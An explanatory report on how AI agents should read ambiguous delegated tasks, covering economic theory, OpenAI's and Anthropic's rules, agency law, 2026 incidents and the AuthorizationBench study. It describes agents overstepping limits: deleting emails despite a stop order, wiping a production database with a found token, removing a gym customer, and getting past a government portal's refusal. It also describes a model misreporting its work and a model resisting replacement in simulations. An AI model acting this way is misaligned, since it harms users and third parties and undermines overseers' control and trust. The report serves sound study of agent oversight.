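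Suppose an AI system runs the new servers and divides ten units of capacity between answering customers quickly and making backups. If x units go to speed and y to backups, the split is worth ln x + ln y to the owner, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Nobody mentioned backups to the system, so its goal is only ln x.

| Speed | Backups | System's score | Worth to the owner |
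|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first the system makes things better for the owner, because she had too little speed. After the halfway point it makes them worse, and towards the end it gives up something very valuable to her for a tiny improvement in its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this must happen when two conditions hold. They assume that the human wants more of every attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the system keeps improving its score as far as it can.

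- Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the human. Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to her must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

If both conditions hold, the system will eventually push the human's welfare below any given level u, no matter which attributes the goal includes, as long as the goal omits at least one. The table illustrates the second condition. If the servers always kept two units for backups, the system would stop at 8 and 2, and the owner would be no worse off than at the start.

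One remedy is to have the system leave unchanged everything the goal doesn't mention. This is safe, but with backups fixed at 8 there is no capacity left to improve speed, so the owner gains nothing. The instruction is also hard to give, because the list of things to leave alone is long and nobody has written it down.

The other remedy is to revise the goal at regular intervals. Each time, the owner names the attribute that matters most to her per unit of capacity. With speed at 2 and backup at 8, a little more speed is worth four times as much to her as the same amount of backup, so she asks for speed. When she checks again later, she stops the system at 5 and 5. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than she can react. If it might be wasteful, the only way to guarantee that she never loses is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell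 show that combining the two remedies, so that the system changes only a couple of named attributes at a time, eventually leads to the best possible state.

This is planned renegotiation with an agent that never bargains over the change. The theorem is also about what happens eventually, and many tasks end long before then. An order to replace the servers is finished when the new ones are running, which limits how far a system can take it. A standing instruction to keep costs down has no such end and seems much closer to the case the theorem describes.

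### Whether principal-agent theory applies

Researchers have so far used the economists' vocabulary but few of their models. They disagree about whether the models help much in understanding AI.

The economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent models to challenge the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which people lose influence to AI systems that pursue crude measures of success or seek power. Hanson took this as a prediction of enormous agency rents (what an agent earns beyond the minimum he would work for) and said the economic literature gave no reason to expect them. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough. AI systems could gain a little from each task and later use what they had accumulated to do damage, and principal-agent models don't cover what an agent does with his earnings.

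The models also assume away much of what worries people about AI. In nearly all of them, the principal knows every action the agent could take, but the most serious accidents would probably involve an action nobody had thought of. An economist could write a model in which the principal overlooks a harmful action, but it would predict harm only because the economist had built it in. Few models have a principal who is less capable than her agent, and small changes in the assumptions of those that do can change their results a lot. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Similarly, in the delegation models, a $90,000 cap works because the manager can't exceed it, but with a capable AI system we would first need to know whether the cap would hold.

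So it would be a mistake to take comfort from the modest losses in those models. They don't show that AI is dangerous either.

A more basic disagreement is whether AI agents have interests of their own. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, writes that an AI agent "has no inherent values". People program its objectives, and conflict arises because nobody can specify them completely and correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took much the same view in 2016. LaCroix still finds the principal-agent framework useful, partly because differences in information cause trouble even when the goals match. An AI system with exactly the owner's goals will still miss the insurer's deadline if she doesn't mention it. He adds that an AI system often has several principals who want different things, such as its developer, its user and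 the people it affects, so a gap in its instructions also raises the question of whose wishes should fill it.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite view in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They study systems in which one AI agent delegates parts of a task to others. The supervisor doesn't see everything its subordinates have read or how they reached their answers, so it faces hidden information and hidden action. They also argue that agents built on language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement, and may deceive others to pursue them. If so, economists' tools for dealing with self-interested people should apply to these agents.

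Some of their evidence comes from simulated settings in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. This shows that a model can act against its principal under pressure, but it is weaker evidence that the model brings a lasting interest to ordinary tasks. LaCroix's claim also proves less than it seems to, because an objective that comes entirely from training can still lead a system to make the same kind of error every time, as the boat-racing system did. For a principal deciding how much to delegate, such repeated error is a bias, whether or not it counts as an interest.

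The disagreement matters more for some remedies than for others. Spending limits, rules about when to ask, and regular reviews can help with either kind of agent, because they restrict choices or pass on information. Bonuses and threats of dismissal need an agent that wants something the principal can give or withhold. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold-mine owner who can't see how hard his worker digs. Paying the worker $100 for finding a rich deposit, and nothing otherwise, raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. It isn't obvious what would replace the $100 for an AI system. Extra computing power might, but then the principal would need a system that wants more of it, and she might well not want a system like that.

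## 2023–2026: Rules proposed for AI agents' discretion

AI developers can't threaten an agent with dismissal, so they write rules about when it should act and when it should ask, and train it to follow them. In December 2023, OpenAI staff published an early set, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. It recommended that an agent get a person's approval before consequential actions and, when unsure what the user wants, ask or take the least disruptive course. OpenAI and Anthropic now have much longer instructions for their own models. Lawyers and software engineers have also made proposals, partly because a developer's rules don't settle who pays when an agent misreads an instruction.

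### What OpenAI tells its models

The current version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's instructions for its models, dates from 29 October 2026 and replaced one from 18 August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company concedes that its current models don't fully meet that aim, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

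The rules begin with an order of authority. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has five levels:

- root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override
- system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change
- instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on the model
- instructions from users
- guidelines, which give way to hints and context.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found this order essentially unchanged. Web pages, files and the output of other programs have no authority unless someone on the list grants it. If an agent finds a note in a folder that reads "delete everything before 2024", it shouldn't treat the note as an instruction.

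OpenAI also attaches defaults to these levels. A user must override a user-level default explicitly, but can override a guideline implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Shavell wanted people to be able to mark the terms they really meant, and OpenAI does something similar by setting how clearly a user must contradict each of its defaults.

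OpenAI warns against two mistakes when instructions have gaps. One is reading the instructions only literally, which fails in cases nobody anticipated. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which leaves the model "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. If the model predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it can say so, but it mustn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

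Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a milder example, in which a user has told the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then order it if he confirms. Although the wording of his instruction also covers cupcakes for his child's class, the model should order those without checking, because they have nothing to do with the impulses he wanted to curb.

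OpenAI also wants the model to check with the user when an opportunity comes up that she might want. The office manager's five-year rental offer is one such opportunity.

The rules are stricter once the model starts acting for someone. Clubic reports that before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a definite scope, in this case a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It must then stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

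When an agent drafts the scope and the user only approves it, the agent can prevent ambiguity more easily than the user can. A model that proposes "travel costs up to $4,000" and then counts a hotel upgrade as travel is therefore in much the same position as the brokers who wrote the unclear cable in the 1893 shipping case.

Clubic gives two more cases in which a broad permission is narrower than its wording. In the first, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In the second, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details.

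The October version also moved the rule on controlling side effects, meaning whatever an action does besides what the user asked for, from root level to a user-level default. On paper, a user can now waive it by saying so. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports output from one of Anthropic's Claude models saying that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI did keep a related rule at root level. Unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, the model must treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. It also must not get around a prohibition by handing the forbidden step to another agent.

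### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened.

Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" is too literal, because they would probably like several to choose from. Supplying a new argument is too liberal when someone wants help with the flow of an essay. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer wastes time, it should look for ways to keep working, such as leaving a question for a person or making choices that are easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive step.

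If Claude disagrees with an instruction, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns, ask for further authorisation or decline, and to avoid drastic action on its own. It should preferably object before starting, since a half-finished job can be worse than a finished one or one never begun. The office manager is in a similar legal position, since she may argue with the owner or resign but may not override the owner's decision.

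### Forty files nobody mentioned

Suppose the owner tells an AI agent to "tidy the shared folder". It sorts the invoices and contracts, then finds 40 spreadsheets that nobody has mentioned and nobody has opened for two years.

OpenAI's example of misunderstanding a task is a model that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. So under the Spec, the agent shouldn't delete the spreadsheets on a guess. Under Anthropic's constitution, ignoring every unnamed file would be too literal and redesigning the firm's records would be too liberal, and deletion is the kind of step the agent should pause before taking. The two documents imply much the same behaviour, which is to finish the safe part of the job, then ask about the rest or do something reversible with it.

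How the agent asks matters a good deal. Let each file have a 1 percent chance of being one the firm needs, in which case losing it costs $500. Clearing away a useless file is worth $1. An interruption about a single file takes $8 of the owner's time, one list of all 40 takes $30, and restoring a file from an archive takes $20. (All these figures are invented.)

| What the agent does with the 40 files | Average gain to the owner |
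|---|---|
| Asks about each one separately | −$280 |
| Deletes them without asking | −$160 |
| Leaves them where they are | $0 |
| Sends her one list and follows her answer | $10 |
| Moves them to an archive and tells her | $32 |

Asking about every file is worse than deleting them all blindly. Archiving them works best here, but only if somebody notices a missing file while it can still be restored.

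The two approaches may reason differently if the owner adds "delete anything that looks old, and don't ask me". Under OpenAI's scheme, she has explicitly waived a user-level default, so the agent has fairly clear permission to delete old drafts. A 2019 payroll file is harder. It looks old, but the agent should expect that she would want to keep it on reflection, which is a reason to check with her despite her instruction. Claude would probably also delete the drafts and ask about the payroll file, but it would decide by weighing her right to make the choice against the harm, relying less on a ranking of defaults.

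The folder is also shared, and some of the spreadsheets may belong to colleagues. The owner can waive her own protection, but it is less clear that she can waive it for colleagues who never agreed to this.

### Who bears the loss

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of agency to describe what can go wrong with AI agents, including hidden information, unclear authority and disloyalty. He warns that the usual remedies for people, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may fail with systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. He proposes new arrangements based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. His proposal supports making someone answerable, but it leaves open who should pay for an honest misreading of an ambiguous order.

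In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare an AI system's incomplete objective with implied authority, the part of an agent's actual authority that covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. They imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The post office charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent who has reason to distrust the post office probably has the authority to choose UPS. If he spends $150, he exceeds his authority and has to pay the extra $50 himself.

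An AI agent has no $50. That matters little if its reading was reasonable, because under the rule from 1872 the principal would bear the loss anyway. If the reading was unreasonable, the loss has to fall on someone the law wasn't aiming at:

- The user may have to pay if she gave the seller good reason to think the agent had authority.
- The seller may lose out if the user's bank reverses the payment. Riedl and Desai expect such reversals to deal with many mistaken purchases.
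- The company that trained or deployed the agent may be liable. They treat this as an unresolved question.

Reversing payments is convenient for users but hard to reconcile with the older cases. The seller never saw the instruction and couldn't have made it clearer. If a user could cancel any purchase by saying that her agent had misunderstood, she would also have less reason to write careful instructions. Riedl and Desai themselves point out that nobody would deal with agents if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the rest.

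They also rely on the checks built into online payment. An agent can't bid far beyond its user's credit limit, because the bank will refuse the payment. These checks stop ruinous purchases but not all unwanted ones. One of their examples is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees, which would pass almost any credit check. During an egg shortage, they add, it isn't obvious whether the agent should pay a high price or buy no eggs.

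A human agent who claims authority he doesn't have can be liable to the seller for the resulting loss, so the seller needn't check every buyer's instructions. An agent who hides that he is acting for someone else can also become personally responsible for the contract. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they act for, so that a restaurant, for example, can tell a regular customer's agent from a bot that resells reservations.

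Their sharpest criticism concerns loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the platform running the agent has a deal with that seller. Since the price is under her limit, the user may never learn that a cheaper option existed. A human agent who did this would breach his duty, but an order of authority that ranks the platform above the user seems to encourage it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* partly answers this criticism by pointing to a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. However, that commitment concerns OpenAI's own intentions, and the pressure in this example comes from another business.

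A more basic objection is that an AI agent can't take on an agent's duties at all. Software can't consent, as legal agency requires, or pay damages for exceeding its authority. Riedl and Desai accept these differences and warn against treating AI systems as people. The commentary to the 2006 Restatement goes further, classing computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the user generally bears the loss from an ambiguous instruction, much as she would if she typed the wrong number into an order form, though she might have a claim against the program's maker.

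The objection seems right about the remedies but less persuasive about the standard. A court can ask what a reasonable agent would have understood by "replace the office servers" without assuming that the software owes anyone a duty. The answer could help the court divide the loss between a user who gave an unclear instruction and a developer whose system interpreted it poorly.

Developers may have their own reasons to adopt these standards early. Riedl and Desai note that eBay's spending of almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeits, helped it defeat a lawsuit by Tiffany. They think a developer that trains its agents in loyalty and disclosure might get similar credit. The analogy is optimistic, since counterfeits are very different from misread instructions.

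### Writing the delegation down

A business that uses an agent can make some of these decisions itself instead of leaving them all to the developer or the courts. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that the business write two documents before building an agent. They complain that teams now bury decisions about authority in prompts and software settings, where few people will review them.

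In one document, the team must justify using an agent by showing, among other things, that nobody can set the steps in advance, that someone can check progress, and that the risk is bounded. The team must also set a threshold for success before it starts. In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges must cut delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patient episodes. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of the document's six tests, so the team should use a simpler program.

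The other document, the delegation policy, covers the agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with others, checks and future changes. It divides authority into three tiers.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act without review | Read the chart, compare medication lists |
| Advisory | Propose, then wait for approval | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
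| Prohibited | Never act, whatever anyone tells it | Sign discharge orders, change standing medication orders |

The policy also has stop conditions. The hospital agent stops if chart data is still missing after two hours, if a system is down, or if a clinician overrides it. Arora and colleagues point out that "keep trying" is itself a decision about what the agent should do. A team that omits a stopping point has made that decision by accident.

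Under such a policy, the office manager would not have to guess which purchases need approval, whom to ask, or when to give up. The prohibited tier also includes anything outside the delegated domain, so a strange offer is no longer allowed merely because no one thought to forbid it. This partly solves the economists' problem with choices nobody listed.

The policy still leaves some cases to interpretation. If a chart lists a patient's allergies as "unknown", someone has to decide whether that counts as missing data. An unlisted action inside the domain, such as messaging the pharmacy to ask about a dose, doesn't clearly belong to any tier. The policy may require the agent to stop when its uncertainty passes a set level, but the agent has to estimate its own uncertainty, and the estimate can be too low, as with Carey's faulty system, which was certain but wrong.

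The proposal is also untested. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, and they present trials on real systems as the next step.

### Whether rules only move the ambiguity

A sceptic could say that all these documents replace one vague instruction with another, since "side effect", "scope" and "too liberally" are also unclear, like "Tidy the folder". Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about OpenAI's new examples: many can be answered from any of several principles, so they are little help with hard cases. The airline fee example fits his description, because inventing a death is a lie and the model would have to refuse even if its scope were unlimited. In a more useful example, the airline might offer to drop the $150 fee if the traveller joins a $20 membership scheme, which is honest and cheap but not something he asked for.

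OpenAI gave the best reply in the 2025 Spec, which explains why it includes defaults. A model could in theory work out many of the answers from general principles, but doing so on the spot is impractical and makes its behaviour less predictable. A default gives the agent an easier question to answer. It can usually tell whether it is about to delete a file without knowing enough about the owner's business to judge whether she would want the file gone. The owner also learns in advance where the agent will stop, and can change the default if it annoys her. Guiding principles in contracts between companies are similarly useful because they narrow what the parties can argue about.

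Written limits also give other people something to test. Someone can put the hospital agent in front of an unsigned discharge order and see whether it signs. Nobody can run so clean a test of whether an agent "acts sensibly". Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 25 of 30 deployed agents came with no published internal safety evaluation, so outsiders often have little else to go on. (How often agents overstep such limits is a separate question, which researchers have begun to measure.)

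This reply works best for actions that someone can name beforehand, such as deleting, paying and signing. It works less well for the five-year rental. OpenAI's instruction to check about new opportunities covers the rental only if the agent recognizes it as a new opportunity rather than just another way to replace the servers.

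## 2025–2026: Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their task

By May 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had collected 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intent, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Reporters covered four incidents from that year in enough detail to compare what the principal asked for with what the agent did. In the first, the principal had given an explicit order. The other three mostly involved limits that nobody had stated, so the legal test of a reasonable reading is more useful for them. Journalists choose striking failures, so these cases can't show how often agents overstep.

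### The inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026), was sorting her email with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a person's computer and accounts. She told it to check another inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

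Yue hadn't said which emails were worth keeping, but this didn't matter because she wanted only a list of suggestions and had kept the decision for herself. When she saw the emails disappearing, she messaged the agent, ordering it to stop. The thread that Krebs on Security (2026) describes includes her screenshots of these messages. The deletions continued until she ran to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

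The agent therefore disobeyed an explicit order to wait and probably a second one to stop. No reading of "don't action" allows an agent to delete anything, so this wasn't a reinterpretation, and a human assistant who did the same couldn't claim to have honestly misunderstood her. The agent could clearly have asked, since she had told it to and was holding her phone at the time.

The failure came during "compaction" of a large inbox, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. Compaction usually means condensing the earlier part of a conversation so that it fits within the amount of text a model can handle at once. If the condensed version left out Yue's order to wait, the agent was working without that order, which would be more like forgetting it than defying it. Forgetting wouldn't help a human agent in law, because an agent who forgets that permission was refused still can't reasonably believe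 he has it.

It does affect the remedy, though, because clearer wording wouldn't have helped if compaction could remove that too. Yue would have been safer with an account setting that let the agent read her email but not delete it, since such a setting works even if compaction removes her instructions.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Testing it there was a sensible precaution, but that inbox was smaller and may never have triggered compaction, so the trial may have been unable to reveal this fault. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, though the next compaction could presumably remove that promise too.

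### The storage volume

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, and the backups stored beside it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

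The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that it searched local files for another way in, found an access token (which works much like a password), and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

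The task apparently didn't cover what to do if the credentials failed. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token could be used to delete a volume, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. PocketOS therefore had no particular reason to forbid that. Crane presumably wanted the agent to finish its work on the test system and leave the live one alone.

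But in a written explanation that Crane published, the agent said it had guessed instead of checking and had violated explicit rules against destructive actions. If that is true, its instructions did not cover the login problem but did include a general prohibition that applied to its solution. The explanation is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour even if the account is false. The Verge advised caution about the details for a similar reason.

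A human contractor could reasonably have treated the login problem as part of the job, since he couldn't continue without fixing it. He might, for example, have reset a test password. He would have had much less reason to think the job included using a token he had come across while searching the company's files, or deleting a volume without checking what was on it. The fact that Railway's system accepted the token doesn't prove that the agent was entitled to delete the volume, just as a seller's invoice doesn't prove that an office manager was entitled to buy.

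The agent could also have stopped and asked, as a trade report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) points out. Suppose that deleting the wrong volume would lose the firm $50,000, and that a question would take $20 of an engineer's time (both figures are invented). Skipping the question would then make sense only if the chance of a mistake was below

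$20 / $50,000 = 1 in 2,500

An agent that hasn't looked at what is on the volume can't reasonably be that confident. A short delay to a routine job on a test system would also have done little harm.

The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). PocketOS has since recovered the data. A principal's right to send new instructions at any time is of very little use when the agent needs only nine seconds. Railway has now introduced a delay before deletions, which should give an owner some time to object. This arrangement is close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation.

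### The waiting list

The third incident comes from TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, which retells a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. A man called Andrew, who was using Claude through OpenClaw, asked it to book a class, and the agent used a flaw in the gym's software to book further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Andrew noticed this and asked whether it could move him further up the waiting list, and it removed a customer who was ahead of him.

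Andrew had told the agent where he wanted to be on the list but hadn't set any limit on how to get him there. His second request, "can you move me up?", may have been either a question about what was possible or a request to do it. That ambiguity matters less than the missing limit, because neither reading covers removing another customer. When Andrew found out, he asked the agent to put the other customer back, which suggests he hadn't wanted them removed. The agent replied that it couldn't.

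The agent probably had no legitimate way to do what he asked. People normally move up a waiting list when someone ahead of them drops out or the gym makes an exception, and the agent could arrange neither by itself. It could have offered to write to the gym. Otherwise it should have told him it couldn't help, as OpenAI expects of a model that can't get an airline fee waived honestly.

The best defence of the agent is that Andrew knew it had already got around one of the gym's limits and then asked it for another favour. In law, a principal's conduct can show what he wants, and a human assistant might have concluded that Andrew didn't care much about the gym's rules. But tolerating an early booking is very different from approving the removal of another customer. Andrew also had no right to approve that, because the place wasn't his. A reasonable assistant would have known this, and could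 have asked Andrew in the same conversation if in doubt.

TechRadar's writer now ends his requests to agents by telling them to use only the options an ordinary user has, leave other people's bookings alone and ask before doing anything irreversible. These instructions would have ruled out both the gym removal and the PocketOS deletion. But Yue had also told her agent to ask first, so such instructions help only if the agent still has them and follows them.

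He also argues that agents cheat because "nobody told them what counts as cheating". That seems only partly right, since a current chatbot would very probably say, if asked, that removing a stranger from a waiting list is unfair. As with the vase, getting the agent to act on that knowledge is harder.

A smaller incident in September more clearly involved two readings of the same permission. Mint reports that Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised that he had set a permission to "Always", but he had thought that Muse would still ask him about offers. The agent's reading seems reasonable, so the 1872 rule would leave Robb with any loss. But the justification for that rule is much weaker here, because Meta, not Robb, wrote the permission prompt. Meta has said it will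 make the prompt clearer.

### The statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that when the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restriction and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records.

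As reported, the task was to answer a question about spending, and it didn't restrict the agent to public sources. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company's models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not directed to" (quoted from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). His claim is easy to believe, even though a company in trouble has good reason to make it, because OpenAI had very little to gain from breaking into a government website to answer such a question.

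The instruction didn't cover this case, but the website had refused the agent access. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister at the time, said that the agent "scaled the fence". Such a refusal would put a human researcher on notice that his task ended there, even if his employer had never mentioned the limit. He would also know that his employer couldn't permit him to open the files, since they belonged to the government. The agent's conduct is therefore even harder to defend than the conduct at PocketOS, where a valid token could at least have misled someone.

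It is less clear whether the agent could have asked. OpenAI found the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and there probably wasn't someone available to answer questions during each of them. But the situation was not the kind of emergency that extends a human agent's authority, and the agent could have reported the public figures and noted that the rest were unavailable.

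The training may have discouraged that. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. If the score depended only on the answer, the agent had no reason to respect the refusal, just as the box-carrying robot had no reason to walk around the vase.

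OpenAI discovered the incident in August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. BOL News reported that officials initially said the agent's contact with three other government sites involved only authorised access to public information, but Information Age's timeline, which draws on documents released in November, includes the failed attempt to get non-public data from the statistics agency. That attempt did no apparent harm, but it still seems to have been an out-of-authorization action, meaning one the principal did not allow, whether or not it causes harm.

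### The model OpenAI didn't release

Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview published in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

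It also wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. This makes the first problem worse, because users can't correct an agent for exceeding its task unless they know it did.

Jain said the model had regressed in both areas compared with its predecessor. OpenAI had reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so progress in one model evidently doesn't guarantee progress in the next. Outsiders can't check these results, which come from the company's own tests. But the bad news is more credible because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want something to launch.

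Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it "hits friction". GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. At PocketOS the friction was a failed login, and on the Australian website it was a refusal. An agent that gave up whenever a login failed would be of little use, since many logins fail only because of a typing error or an expired password. Developers want an agent to persist, but they also need it to recognise when an obstacle is meant to keep it out.

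## 2026: Measuring whether AI agents act, ask or overstep

To estimate how often agents overstep, researchers have to give many agents the same tasks and record everything they do. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with simulated files and accounts so that no real ones were at risk.

### Tasks built from real cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. They started with 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its principal asked, taken from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research. For each case they wrote what they call an authorization contract:

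A = (I, C, O)

I is the principal's instruction, C lists what counts as finishing the task, and O lists the actions that fall outside the task. In one case, a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the programmer's account is in O. An agent that posts the code there and then reports the right fix has finished the task but also overstepped.

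The other 242 tasks are variations on these cases. Every task contains some pressure to overstep. For example, the instruction may be vague, an old order may no longer apply, or a colleague with no authority may say an extra step is fine. Sometimes the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure is malicious text that an outsider planted for the agent to find.

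The simulated environment left the forbidden actions technically possible, but there was always a permitted way to finish. Agents could message a simulated user, who refused forbidden proposals and answered questions but never mentioned the limits unless asked. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it running), for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs. Another model judged each run, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts on overstepping agreed with 97.

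Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, both at high effort and in the same harness. Finishing the job was almost unrelated to overstepping, since 19.1 percent of completed runs also contained a forbidden action. Some agents overstepped without finishing. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure, and it searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and then ran out of steps.

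Overall, the rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high effort (19.1 percent), but it rose for some models and harnesses and fell for others. Presumably an agent can use extra reasoning either to work out its limits or to find a way around them.

The prospect of harm made little difference either. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm, such as leaking private data, agents overstepped 17.9 percent of the time with harm and 20.8 percent without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Tasks without direct harm accounted for more than a third of all overstepping. A test that measured only damage would have missed those runs. It would also pass an agent that ignored an order to wait, as the agent in the email incident did, if the emails it deleted happened to be junk.

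Across 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5 percent) than when they encountered malicious text (17.6 percent). This may be because developers have trained models to distrust planted commands, while a slow approval process or a helpful colleague looks like a normal part of the job.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That seems too strong, because they chose only tasks that would pressure an agent to overstep, and most errands involve much less pressure. But they also counted only the actions on each O list, so an agent that overstepped in an unlisted way would have passed.

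Some of the runs they counted might also be defensible in law. In one group of tasks, the instruction has two plausible readings and only one matches what the principal meant. The 1872 rule might protect a human agent who honestly chose the other reading. It might protect him less if he had noticed both, since he could have asked the simulated user and got an answer at once.

### Whether asking helps

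Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. The rate was about a third lower when agents asked, but asking may not be the cause, because the agents chose when to ask and may have done so mostly in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway.

Suppose that asking has no effect at all, and that there are 100 runs in which the limit is easy to notice and 100 in which it is hard to notice. Agents overstep in 10 percent of the easy runs and 30 percent of the hard ones, whether or not they ask. They ask in half of the easy runs, because they can see that there is something to ask about, but in only a tenth of the hard ones. (These figures are invented.)

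| | Runs with a question | Oversteps among them | Runs without a question | Oversteps among them |
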